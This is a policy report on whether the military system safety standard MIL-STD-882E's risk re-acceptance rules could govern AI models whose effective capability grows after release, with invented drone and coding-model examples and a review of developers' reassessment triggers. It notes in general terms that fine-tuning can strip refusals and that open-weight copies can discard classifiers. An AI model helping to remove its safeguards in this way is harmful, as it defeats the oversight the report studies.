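# Re-accepting the risk of AI models whose capabilities change after release

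## What MIL-STD-882 requires when a system or its use changes

MIL-STD-882 is the United States military's standard for system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a system and tries to remove them or reduce their risk. Before a weapon, a vehicle or a piece of software exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official of sufficient rank must formally accept the risk for the system as it then stands. If the risk later proves higher, an official, often a more senior one, must accept it again. The standard has no single word for this second decision, so this report calls it "re-acceptance".

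The rule bears on a current problem in AI governance. After a developer tests a model, judges its risks tolerable and releases it, the model can become more capable, or people can discover that it was more capable all along. Someone may train it further on a small set of data (fine-tuning), add software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts (a scaffold), or find a better way to get it to show its full ability in a test (elicitation). Scaffolds and better elicitation leave the model's parameters unchanged. Does the decision made at release still cover the model? Developers' safety frameworks, laws and research papers suggest at least four answers: decide afresh after a set amount of change, allow for future improvements at release, reassess on a schedule and whenever new evidence comes in, or accept the risk of each application separately. Most of these documents do not mention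 MIL-STD-882, so any match between them and the military rule is inferred.

### The edition in force

The Pentagon issued the first version of MIL-STD-882 in July 1969. People in defense acquisition had come to regard it as their system safety "bible", according to Robert Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008). EverySpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* (2012), lists the more recent revisions as C (1993), D (2000) and E (2012).

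Revision D, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), was a short document that came out of a drive to simplify procurement. It required an appropriate authority to accept the "residual mishap risk" of each system. Revision E dropped the word "residual". According to *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 conference briefing by Karen Gill, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, this was because Pentagon policy had come to specify that an official must accept a risk before exposure to it. "Residual" suggests risk left over for someone to accept after the engineers have finished. Under revision E, a program may need separate signatures for an early test, a later test and fielding, each accepting the risk as it stands at that point.

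Revision E is still the edition in force, with one amendment. SAI Global's *MIL-STD-882 Revision E Notice 1* (2022) records a notice that validated the 2012 text without replacing it. Change 1 followed on September 27, 2023. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Lori Hales (2023) explained that it was meant to bring the protection of civilians into safety reviews, for instance by considering whether crews can abort a weapon after launch. The other edits she lists replaced references to Instruction 5000.02, the Pentagon's rulebook for buying and maintaining systems, with "DoDI 5000 series" and reworded section 4.1 to make it contractually binding. She lists no edit aimed at the paragraphs on re-acceptance, so their 2012 wording very probably stands, with the reference updated.

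Revision E still appears to be current, though a revision F may follow. Federal policy favors standards written outside government, and a joint working group spent 2022 looking for one that could replace MIL-STD-882E. The group fully evaluated only one of 31 candidates, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010, and rejected it. The defects Hales lists include the lack of any requirement to get approval before exposing people to a hazard. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that the group had found 62 gaps in the current text, and that a revision F would follow only if the group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. GlobalSpec's catalog record, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed Change 1 as "active, Most Current" in June 2026. A local safety supplement from May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*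 (2026), also cites revision E.

### How the standard rates a hazard, and who accepts it

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that kills, injures, causes illness, or damages property or the environment. Analysts rate each hazard by severity and probability. The four severity categories, from most to least severe, are Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal and Negligible. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant harm to the environment or a loss of at least $10 million. Negligible includes losses under $100,000 and injuries that cause no lost workdays. The six probability levels run from Frequent to Improbable and then Eliminated. Analysts may use Eliminated only when the hazard no longer exists, so they cannot assign it on the basis of training or warning labels.

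The two ratings together make a risk assessment code. A Catastrophic hazard of Improbable probability is a 1E, for example. Each code falls under one of four risk levels in the central table of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012):

| Severity | Improbable (E) | Remote (D) | Occasional (C) | Probable (B) | Frequent (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Medium | Serious | High | High | High |
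| Critical (2) | Medium | Medium | Serious | High | High |
| Marginal (3) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Serious | Serious |
| Negligible (4) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. The standard refers to Instruction 5000.02 for the list of officials, which Gill quotes. The program manager, the government official who runs the project, accepts Medium and Low risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks. The component acquisition executive, the head of procurement for a military department or agency, accepts High risks. A briefing by the Air Force (2005) shows the same three officials under the earlier revision D, with Low risks accepted "as directed".

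Serious and High risks also need the agreement of a user representative, who speaks for the command whose people will face the hazard and has the same rank as the accepting official. It is a little unclear how much power this gives the users. Gill calls their concurrence a recommendation and notes that the official may still refuse a risk to which the users have agreed. Forbes (2015), in an Air Force briefing, wrote that the arrangement lets operators and maintainers "prevent acceptance of a risk that they find unacceptable". These statements can both be true if the official and the users can each refuse a risk. The standard requires the user representative's "formal concurrence" before every Serious or High risk acceptance decision, which fits Forbes's account better than the word "recommendation".

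### The paragraphs that govern change

Three provisions of MIL-STD-882 are relevant when a system or its use changes. Paragraphs 4.3.7 and 4.3.8 are in section 4, which binds any program whose contract requires the standard, while Task 304 is optional.

Under paragraph 4.3.7, the program must have the right authority accept the risks before "exposing people, equipment, or the environment to known system-related hazards". This duty covers only known hazards. For the life of the system, the government keeps the configuration and the documents that supported the decision, so a later reviewer can compare the present system with the one whose risk was accepted. After fielding, mishap reports, user feedback and experience with similar systems may reveal new hazards or show that analysts rated a known risk too high or too low. An official must then accept "the revised risk" under the same instruction.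 A note adds that one system may need several acceptances in its lifetime, and that the program must record each of them in its hazard tracking system, a running log of hazards, mitigations and decisions.

Paragraph 4.3.8 requires the program office to keep looking for hazards throughout the system's life. The office has to consider changes in interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, along with new mishap data and data on the system's condition. The list is explicitly open-ended. The people who manage risk must have some procedure for learning of these changes, and the standard suggests that they take part in configuration control, the process by which a program approves and records alterations. If the office discovers a new hazard, or determines that a known one has "a higher risk level than previously assessed", an official must formally accept the new or revised risk.

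That list includes users and missions along with hardware and software, so a truck that switches from carrying rations to carrying fuel counts as changed even if nobody has modified it. This is consistent with the standard's broad definition of a system, which includes people, data and services as well as equipment.

Task 304 gives the contractor more detailed duties. For every engineering change proposal (a formal request to alter a design) and every change notice, temporary or permanent, the contractor looks for hazards that the change would create or modify, assesses the risks, and works out whether the change could itself remove or reduce them. The contractor does similar work for deficiency reports, mishaps on the same or similar systems, and requests to depart from a requirement. The task sets no threshold of size or importance.

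Under MIL-STD-882E, "Each desired task shall be specifically called out in a contract," so a contract that cites the standard but names no tasks binds the contractor only to sections 3 and 4. Revision D had moved the task descriptions into a separate reference collection, and revision E restored them at the request of government and industry. An appendix of guidance marks Task 304 as generally applicable from engineering development through operation and support, but a program can leave it out. Without it, the program would still have to learn of changes under 4.3.8 and have any higher risk accepted, though the contractor would not be obliged to examine each proposal as it arrives.

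### A changed system and a changed estimate

Two kinds of event can trigger these provisions. The first is a change to the system or its use, such as when engineers fit a new component, a program office loads new software, or a commander sends the system on a mission that its analysts never considered. The second is new knowledge about a system that has not changed, such as when a mishap report shows that an aircraft failure its analysts called Improbable has already happened twice.

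The closing sentences of 4.3.7 concern the second kind of event, since they mention only sources of data. Paragraph 4.3.8 puts both kinds in one list, which includes software, missions and mishap reports. Task 304 also covers both, because it applies to change proposals and deficiency reports.

Hardware changes, changes in use and new knowledge are noticed in different ways. Someone generally has to ask permission to change the hardware, and configuration control can catch the change at that point. A change in use may leave far fewer records. New knowledge depends on somebody reporting a fault and somebody else connecting the report to an old assessment. No approval process would catch it, because nobody has proposed anything.

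When new knowledge shows that the earlier estimate was wrong, the text is clear enough that an official has to accept the corrected one. When the system changes, the text is less clear about whether the old acceptance lapses at once or only if the risk has gone up. Sections 3 and 4 never state that a change by itself ends an acceptance, and the re-acceptance sentence in 4.3.8 applies only after somebody discovers a new hazard or determines that a risk level has risen.

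Gill's briefing gives a stricter answer. She writes on six slides that risk acceptances are "valid for a given system configuration and operational parameters and environment". Read literally, this means the original acceptance no longer covers a system that gets new software or moves to a new climate, even if the danger has not grown. She cites Instruction 5000.02 and a draft of the Pentagon's acquisition guidebook, so this is a consultant's reading of policy, and the standard itself contains no such sentence. Her reading does have support in the standard, which defines "event risk" as the risk of a hazard in "a specified hardware/software configuration during an event" and gives fielding as an example of an event. The requirement to keep the configuration on file would also have little point if the configuration did not limit what the official had accepted.

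In her scenarios, staff review the setup for hazards before a test, or before a series of tests in which the system and test environment keep the same configuration, and the right official accepts each risk. Before fielding, officials accept each risk at its "current" level, meaning the level for the system as actually configured. The program manager may be aiming for a lower target level, but a planned mitigation doesn't lower the current level until it is in place and someone has verified it. If the risk level rises after fielding, officials must accept the risk again before exposure continues. In practice, they may accept the higher risk for a limited time because the alternative is to ground the fleet.

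Even Gill, though, ties the new signature to increased risk, writing that the same hazard may need several acceptances for different events "if the risk has increased". Her statements about configurations and increases are consistent if any change requires the program to reassess the risk, but only an increase requires an official to sign again. That reading is sensible and compatible with 4.3.8, but neither Gill nor the standard states it, and a stricter program could cite her six slides to require a new signature after every configuration change.

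### Any revised risk, or only a higher level

The two mandatory paragraphs also differ on how much a risk estimate must change before the risk has to be accepted again. Paragraph 4.3.7 requires acceptance of "the revised risk" whether it has gone up or down. Paragraph 4.3.8 requires acceptance when there is a new hazard or a higher risk *level*. The standard defines risk as the combination of severity and probability, and risk level as one of the four labels in the table. Both paragraphs therefore apply when a known hazard moves to a higher risk level, but only 4.3.7 applies when its risk rises within the same level.

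| What the program learns | Acceptance under 4.3.7 | Acceptance under 4.3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A new hazard exists | Required | Required |
| A known risk has risen to a higher level | Required | Required |
| A known risk has risen within its level | Required | Not mentioned |
| A known risk has fallen | Required | Not mentioned |

On a literal reading, 4.3.7 governs, because a program that follows it also satisfies 4.3.8, but not the reverse, and nothing in 4.3.8 cancels the broader duty. Practice seems to favor the narrower rule in 4.3.8. Gill summarizes the rule for fielded systems as a new acceptance when a risk level increases, and she gives no equivalent rule in that summary for a risk that falls or rises a little. The case for the narrower rule is that estimates shift with every new batch of data, and officials asked to sign for each shift would soon sign without reading. A lower risk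 also exposes nobody to more risk than the official already accepted.

A middle reading would treat a risk as "revised" when its code changes, since the standard has programs express each assessed risk as a code. For example, a Critical hazard that moves from Improbable to Remote goes from 2E to 2D but stays Medium. On this reading the program manager would accept the risk again, whereas under 4.3.8 alone nobody would. The text does not settle which reading is right, and the difference matters most for risks that grow without crossing into a new level.

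### A hazard that climbs from level to level

Suppose a military drone carries a weapon whose release mechanism could operate on the ground and kill a member of the crew. The example is invented, but the ratings and officials come from the standard and the instruction. The hazard is rated Catastrophic throughout the example because it could cause a death.

At fielding, the analysts judge the accident Improbable. The risk code is 1E and the risk level is Medium, so the program manager accepts the risk. The user representative takes part in the process but does not have to concur formally.

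A year later, deficiency reports describe two mechanisms that came close to releasing. Nobody has altered the drone, but the analysts now raise the accident's probability to Remote. The risk assessment code becomes 1D and the risk level rises to Serious, so the program manager can no longer accept the risk. A program executive officer must do so, with the user representative's formal concurrence.

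Then units begin to operate the drone from ships, where powerful radio transmitters nearby can interfere with the mechanism. This time the use has changed, and the analysts raise the accident's probability to Occasional. The code is now 1C and the level High, so the decision goes to the component acquisition executive. Both paragraphs require a new acceptance at each of these steps, and the official who decides is more senior each time.

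If the accident became Probable and then Frequent, the risk would still be High, so 4.3.8 would not call for another acceptance. A Critical hazard, which is less severe, reaches Serious only at Occasional and High only at Probable. Marginal hazards never rise above Serious, and Negligible hazards never rise above Medium, however often they occur.

The numbers in Appendix A show how much room there is inside a level. They are examples and bind nobody, but they attach a range to each word:

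- Improbable: less than one in a million
- Remote: from one in a million up to one in a thousand
- Occasional: from one in a thousand up to one in a hundred
- Probable: from one in a hundred up to one in ten
- Frequent: one in ten or more

The probability is the number of mishaps divided by a measure of exposure that the program chooses, such as flight hours, missile firings or the life of a single item.

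Suppose the program executive officer accepts the drone's risk while its accident is Remote, with an estimated probability of one in a million over the life of one drone. Better data later put the probability at nine in ten thousand. The risk is now 900 times higher, and the expected number of accidents in a fleet of 1,000 drones has risen from 0.001 to 0.9. The hazard is still a 1D and still Serious. The original signature stands under 4.3.8, and it also stands under the middle reading, because the code has not changed. Only the literal reading of 4.3.7 requires the matter to go back to the officer. If the estimate then rises by one ninth, to ten in ten thousand, the hazard becomes High and goes to the component acquisition executive.

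The Medium level covers an even wider range of probabilities. Improbable has no lower limit, so the probability of a Catastrophic hazard can rise from one in a billion to just under one in a million, nearly a thousandfold, under the program manager's original acceptance. For a Critical hazard, Medium covers both Improbable and Remote, so a rise from one in a billion to nine in ten thousand, a factor of 900,000, would not trigger 4.3.8.

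A larger fleet can have a similar effect. If a program sets its probability levels by the life of one item and then buys ten times as many items, the expected number of accidents rises tenfold while the probability for each item stays the same. The standard also describes the levels for a whole fleet, and Appendix A advises programs to define the fleet's size.

A program could try to narrow the bands, since the standard permits tailored definitions and a tailored table with formal approval. But the Air Force (2014) told its program offices that they could tailor the probability levels only by adding numbers consistent with the existing descriptions. An office can therefore move the edge of Remote a little but can't split Remote in two.

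Where a program has no failure rates, the mandatory text relies on verbal descriptions of probability. A lethal hazard is rated Medium if it is judged "So unlikely, it can be assumed occurrence may not be experienced" and Serious if it is judged "Unlikely, but possible to occur". An analyst's choice between those two phrases determines whether the decision to accept the risk goes to a program executive officer.

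The Department of Defense says that the probability of failure of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data", so it gives programs another method for software. Analysts combine the severity of the possible mishap with the software's degree of control over the hardware, rated on a scale from autonomous to no safety impact. The resulting index determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. For autonomous software that could cause a death, the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

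If the program omits or does not finish that work, the software's contribution to risk is recorded as High. The program manager must then fund the work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a High risk. This differs from the ordinary table, which gives no rating to a hazard that nobody has studied. By the same logic, a program that rewrote such software would hold a High risk until it repeated the analysis, although the text does not spell out this case.

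## How a released model changes, and which part of the rule covers each change

The staff of a military program know when they have rewritten its software, but the developer of a released AI model may not know that anything has changed, because customers and strangers can get more out of the model without touching the copy on the developer's servers. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. This report uses "effective capability" to mean what the model can do for a particular person, which depends on the weights and on the software, instructions, computing power and further training that the person applies.

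### Six ways a model's effective capability shifts

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that its answers come closer to a small set of examples. A developer may fine-tune its own model to make it better at programming. A customer may upload examples to the developer's servers and rent the resulting version. If the model is open-weight, meaning its weights are published, anyone can fine-tune a copy on their own computer. The examples may teach the model a new skill, or they may teach it to stop refusing certain requests, which gives users access to skills the model already had. Some methods leave the original weights alone and store the adjustments in a small extra file that loads beside them, so a check that the original file is intact would not detect the change.

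A new scaffold or tool changes what happens to the model's text. On its own, a model only writes text. A scaffold finds the commands in that text, runs them, and returns the results to the model for another turn. The model can then write a program, see that it fails, and try to fix it. If the scaffold also stores notes, the model can work on tasks too long to handle in one go. Anyone who can send requests to the model can write a scaffold.

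A larger computing budget lets the model reason for longer before it answers, or lets the user run many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a task 1% of the time would have about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The real gain is often smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also needs some way to recognize the good answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes and much harder for an untested chemical recipe.

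Better elicitation means finding out how to get more from the model. Testers may reword a request, add worked examples, or fix a scaffold that was garbling the model's commands, and so get the model to do a task it could have done all along. Testers and users use the same techniques, so one discovery can count twice, first by correcting the estimate of what the model could always do, and then, once users adopt the technique, by changing how people use the model.

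Developers may also replace a product's weights, sometimes without changing its name, or edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. They may change its safeguards, such as a classifier, a second model that screens requests and answers. Loosening a classifier lets users reach more of the model's skills without adding new ones.

Finally, a model can gain new users or uses. The developer may extend access from a few vetted testers to the public, or a customer may move a model it bought for office work into a clinic. The model is the same, but some of the new users may know how to get more out of it, and a mistake may now hurt somebody.

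### What a model's configuration contains

If a risk acceptance applies to a configuration, somebody has to write down what that configuration is. The definitions in the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E are broad enough to cover an AI model. The standard defines software as a combination of "computer instructions and computer data", including commercial and re-used software. Weights and system prompts are computer data. A system includes people and performs its function "within a stated environment", so the description should also include who may use the model and what work they may do with it.

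For a released model, the file would need at least:

- the exact version of the weights, with any extra file of adjustments
- the system prompt
- the tools the model can call, and the scaffold that calls them
- the safeguards, their settings, and the evidence that they work
- the largest computing budget allowed for one task
- the permitted users and uses

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations, contains a similar list. It calls for military programs to document a system's architecture, models, data, expected use and scope of operations, including "foreseeable misuse". It does not mention the computing budget. That omission would matter a great deal for a model that gets better at a task the longer it works, though little for a program that sorts photographs.

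The entry for safeguards needs the most detail, because the accepted risk may depend on one of them. The standard ranks mitigations from most to least effective: design changes, engineered features that interrupt an accident, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. By analogy, a classifier that blocks an answer is an engineered feature, and a policy forbidding certain uses is closer to a sign. For hazards that could be Catastrophic or Critical, the standard advises against relying only on signs, procedures and training. If the file recorded only "safeguards in place", a later reviewer could not tell whether the accepted risk depended on the classifier or on the policy.

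A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep most of these items unchanged, but the developer of an open-weight model can keep only the published file unchanged. Anyone who downloads that file can discard the system prompt and the classifier, remove the limit on computing, and connect any tool. An acceptance tied to the full list would therefore apply to the developer's own service and very few of the copies running elsewhere.

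### Which trigger fits each route

The standard was not written for language models, so the matches in this table are inferences from its text. The end of 4.3.7 covers new data that correct an old estimate, and 4.3.8 covers changes that bring a new hazard or a higher risk level.

| Route | What changed | Who changed it | Can the developer see it? | Closest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | The weights | The developer | Yes | Software change (4.3.8, and Task 304 if the contract includes it) |
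| Fine-tuning by a customer on the developer's servers | The weights of the customer's version | The customer | Usually, since the examples and the new version are on its servers | Software change |
| Fine-tuning by a stranger | The weights of a downloaded copy | Anyone with the published weights | Only if the stranger makes it known | Software change, but with no proposal to review |
| New scaffold or tool | The software around the model | The developer, a customer or an outside programmer | Its own, yes; other people's, at most as a pattern in their requests | Change of interface or software |
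| Larger computing budget | The reasoning or attempts spent on a task | The developer or the user | Yes on its own servers, unless the user splits the work among accounts | None by name; the nearest is "mission(s) or profile(s)" |
| Better elicitation | Only the estimate | A tester, researcher or user | Only if its own testers find it or somebody reports it | New knowledge (end of 4.3.7) |
| Update to weights, system prompt or safeguards | The model or the developer's controls | The developer | Yes | Software change |
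| New users or uses | Who applies the model, and to what | The developer or a customer | New accounts, yes; new uses, only in part | Change of users or mission |

Updates and the developer's own fine-tuning are the closest to ordinary engineering changes, because someone proposes them and a reviewer can assess the hazards before the new version is released. A customer's fine-tuning can get the same review if the developer inspects the new version before switching it on. Strangers who modify a downloaded copy don't propose their changes to anyone, so those changes don't go through this review.

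Change control also doesn't cover outside scaffolds, but one passage in the standard fits them fairly well. It advises programs to re-evaluate how much control each software function has when they include older software in a "system of systems", meaning connected systems that together provide some capability. If a model gives a technician safety-related information that he weighs before acting, its software would probably count as "Influential", the second-lowest of the standard's five categories of control. If a scaffold lets the same model operate the equipment, and nobody can step in before an accident, the software becomes "Autonomous", the highest category.

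For an accident that could kill, the move takes the software from the third level of required analysis to the first. If the program doesn't do that analysis, the rating it must record rises from Medium to High. This can all happen without a change in the weights. However, the passage says "should" rather than "shall", and a program would struggle to meet the first level's requirements, which include an analysis of the code. The Department of Defense testing office's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that a learned model's parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation.

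A bigger computing budget is the hardest change to match to a part of the rule. The list in 4.3.8 is open-ended, so a program may consider the budget, but a reviewer who checks only the named items could easily miss it.

The rule clearly covers better elicitation, by contrast, because the end of 4.3.7 lists "experience with similar systems" as a source of new data. If a researcher finds a prompt that unlocks a skill in a rival company's model, that counts as experience with a similar system and could justify revising the estimate before anyone tries the prompt on the developer's own model.

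### A year with the same weights

Suppose a developer voluntarily applies the military rule to a model that writes and repairs software. It runs the model on its own servers and never alters the weights. Company managers stand in for the officials. The hazard is that the model, while doing a user's task, damages a computer it was not supposed to touch and somebody dies as a result, which makes the hazard Catastrophic. The analysts measure probability per task and use the example ranges in the standard's appendix. The events and estimates are invented.

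In January, users can only type requests and read the answers. The analysts put the probability below one in a million, which counts as Improbable, so the risk level is Medium and the program manager's counterpart accepts the risk. The file records the weights, the system prompt, the safeguards, the absence of tools, a limit of one attempt per task, and software firms as the permitted users.

In March, a programmer outside the company publishes a scaffold that lets the model run commands on a user's machine. Paragraph 4.3.8 suggests including risk staff in the configuration control process, but that does not help them here because the programmer never asked for permission. The standard requires no new signature while the developer is unaware of the scaffold. In April the developer's staff notice it, test the model with it, and estimate the probability at one in 100,000. The hazard's probability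 is now Remote and its risk level is Serious. Both paragraphs require acceptance of the risk, this time by the counterpart of a program executive officer.

In June, the developer raises the limit to 50 attempts per task. If each attempt carries the same small, independent chance of an accident, the probability per task rises to about one in 2,000. This is still Remote, so 4.3.8 does not require another acceptance despite the fiftyfold increase, although a literal reading of 4.3.7 does. If the analysts had measured probability per attempt, the estimate would have stayed at one in 100,000 and neither paragraph would have applied. The standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions of probability but does not specify the unit, and here the choice of unit determines whether the estimate reflects the higher limit.

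In August, a researcher publishes a way of wording requests that makes the model much better at getting past login screens, a skill the January tests missed. The analysts now estimate one accident in 500 tasks, which is Occasional, and the risk level becomes High. Both paragraphs require a new acceptance at the most senior rank. The January official accepted a risk that was already higher than the analysts believed. The standard requires an official to accept the corrected risk, but it does not require anyone to revisit the January decision.

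In October, the developer opens the model to contractors who maintain hospital computers. An accident there is more likely to kill someone, so the estimate rises to one in 50. Because the users have changed, 4.3.8 requires the developer to consider the change, but the risk was already High, the highest level. Whether 4.3.8 requires a signature depends on how the analysts worded the hazard in January. "Damages a computer outside its task" already covers a hospital, but if they wrote "damages another firm's office computer", they would have to record a new hazard, and both paragraphs would then require acceptance.

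Under Gill's stricter reading, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, use and environment, so the scaffold, the larger budget and the new users would each need a new signature, regardless of the estimate. A local rule for one U.S. Air Force test complex, which requires risks to be "re-assessed and re-accepted" when staff modify a system, would also require new signatures, at least if an outsider's scaffold counts as a modification. A rule based only on configuration would miss the August discovery, because every item in the file was the same the day before and the day after.

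In December, a criminal uses the model and the public scaffold to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies. It is unclear whether the standard covers this, because it defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. A developer could argue that it did not intend the death and rate the risk anyway. But an equally natural reading leaves deliberate attacks to security staff, in which case there is no system safety risk to accept again. Kapusta and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining a mishap as any event that results in a harm, including undesirable effects on society. Applying the military rule to deliberate misuse of AI would require a similar change.

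### Defense guidance on AI

MIL-STD-882E has a category for autonomous software but no guidance on machine learning. Green (2023) made this point in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, presented at a defense industry conference, where he spoke for himself and not for the Pentagon. He quoted the cover letter of a draft revision F, which an Air Force command had written in January 2021. The letter said that analysts had long assumed software was deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), that machine learning had made that assumption outdated, and that the existing guidance was "woefully lacking". The draft included some safety tasks for contractors, but its table for deciding how much analysis an AI function needs was unfinished.

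That draft has not become a standard, and Hales lists nothing about AI among the edits in Change 1. When DeLuca and Vega described the working group in October 2024, its specialist members included the Pentagon's AI office. If the group chose revision, the plan was to prepare revision F in increments and then settle on a revision G. New rules on AI could therefore arrive in pieces over several years.

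Laurence Mutuel works in the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which certifies equipment as safe for soldiers. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, she judged current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI. She contrasted the "static capability growth" they assume with "semi-static capability growth with AI". Her office had begun to update its software safety regulation, and her chart of the affected processes includes the criteria for a software change. She also expected the commands that receive an AI system to become responsible for monitoring it. The duty to notice changes would then fall on the people closest to the system's use, who may know the least about how the model works.

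The Pentagon's testing offices have published more than its system safety community has. The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 gives the "rapid pace of configuration changes" as one reason test teams cannot easily generalize from a particular test, which weakens any risk acceptance that relies on such a test. The guidebook leaves several subjects to later releases, including generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and a fuller account of testers' role in risk management and safety engineering. Both bear directly on language models. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing and runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors a system as it operates and can intervene. Both could catch a change in behavior after fielding, but neither determines who must then accept the risk.

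Two binding Department of Defense documents apply to narrower groups of systems. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for weapons with autonomous functions and has its own rule on retesting after a change. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Neither covers a general-purpose model on a company's servers unless the military builds it into a system.

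Kapusta and colleagues come closest to a rule for systems that change after deployment. They expect an AI system's performance to change because the system learns, receives updates, or is used in different circumstances. Under their proposal, a program reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when somebody identifies a potential unanticipated risk. The program also controls modifications, and they expect retraining to be a common one. The proposal is not binding and leaves roles, methods and acceptable levels of risk to each program.

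Its wording could cover every route in the table, since a stranger's scaffold might count as a major change and a newly discovered prompt as an unanticipated risk. But it seems to be meant for other changes. Its examples are retraining, worn sensors, and incoming data that no longer resemble the training data. The information it says programs should collect includes feedback from operators and other interested parties, new regulations, and reports on deployments, maintenance and failures. A program could collect all of that and still miss a prompt that somebody had discovered on another copy of the same model.

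## The case for reassessing after a set amount of change

A program that relies on reports will miss problems that nobody reports. One remedy is to set, before release, an amount of change after which the developer must retest the model, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The amount might be an increase in training computation or a number of months. Several AI developers and the European Union have adopted triggers of this kind, though they were not applying MIL-STD-882. The European Union uses its trigger to decide when a company that alters another company's model becomes responsible for it.

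The main argument for fixed triggers is that a number chosen in advance leaves staff less to judge when an update is ready to ship. The people who judge whether an update is big enough to need new tests usually work for the company that wants to ship it. Outsiders can also check a number more easily than a judgment. Anyone who knows the date of the last assessment can count six months, but nobody outside the company can say with much confidence whether an update was "significant".

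Fixed triggers, like military change control, also require a review without anyone first having to show that a change is dangerous. Under Task 304, a contractor examines every proposed change for hazards. A numerical trigger is more lenient because it ignores changes below the set number. But it avoids a weakness of paragraph 4.3.8, which requires a new signature only after somebody finds a new hazard or a higher risk level. A developer that doesn't retest its model is unlikely to find either.

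### Triggers that count compute and months

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote the most detailed triggers. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff would "routinely" check new and existing models to see whether any was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

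- The model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as many operations, and its new algorithms get twice as much out of each one, effective compute rises fourfold. Nobody can measure the gain from algorithms directly, so Anthropic defined the increase by the model's performance. A model has K times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with K times the training computation.

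Suppose a developer knows from experience that each doubling of computation adds 10 points to a model's score on a coding test. The last assessed model scored 40 and the new one scores 60. The old recipe would have needed two doublings to gain those 20 points, so K is 2 × 2 = 4 and the trigger applies, even if the new model used no more computation than the old one. Anthropic planned to combine several sets of data, such as coding and science. It warned that the concept was "fairly new" and that Anthropic might replace the measure.

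The definition applies to a "pretrained" model, one that has been through the main training run but not the later refinements. Fine-tuning, better prompts and new scaffolds all fell under the six-month condition. Anthropic used calendar time for that condition because it had no metric for the size of the improvements. The interval was therefore the same whether the model's capabilities had barely changed or had doubled.

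Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed, small improvements added up. Three successive versions that each improved by a factor of 1.6 would together improve by a factor of 4.1 and require an assessment. A rule that compared each version only with its predecessor would not require one for any of the three. Counting cumulative change is an advantage over the military standard's risk levels, where a risk can grow several hundredfold within one level.

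Anthropic hoped to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was still far enough below the capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. They had to decide even if the tests found no change, which made the policy stricter on this point than either of MIL-STD-882's paragraphs on re-acceptance.

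The policy said "routinely" without giving an interval, so it set no deadline for noticing that a trigger had been met. It was also unclear whether the six months were counted separately for each model. If Anthropic had assessed a stronger model in May, an older model still on sale would hardly be "notably more capable" than that one, so it might not need its own assessment. Skipping the older model would usually be safe, because tests that cleared the stronger model are also evidence about the weaker one, but an outsider could not tell from the text which models were due for a test.

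In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. This allowed more growth in compute than Anthropic's rule but less time for fine-tuning progress, though DeepMind described it only as an aim. The 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Developers had no agreed way to choose the factor, and the range from two to six suggests that each company was making a rough guess.

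### OpenAI's judgment-based rule

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has since given up its number. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. The examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent, even one used only inside the company, that substantially advances what its systems can do. They also include two kinds of change to a model already in use:

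- a "significant change in the deployment conditions", such as enabling fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if it makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
- incremental updates, or smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases.

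Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, if the company has found that a model is below its High threshold, versions that it fine-tunes, compresses or distills from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, notes that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this provision.

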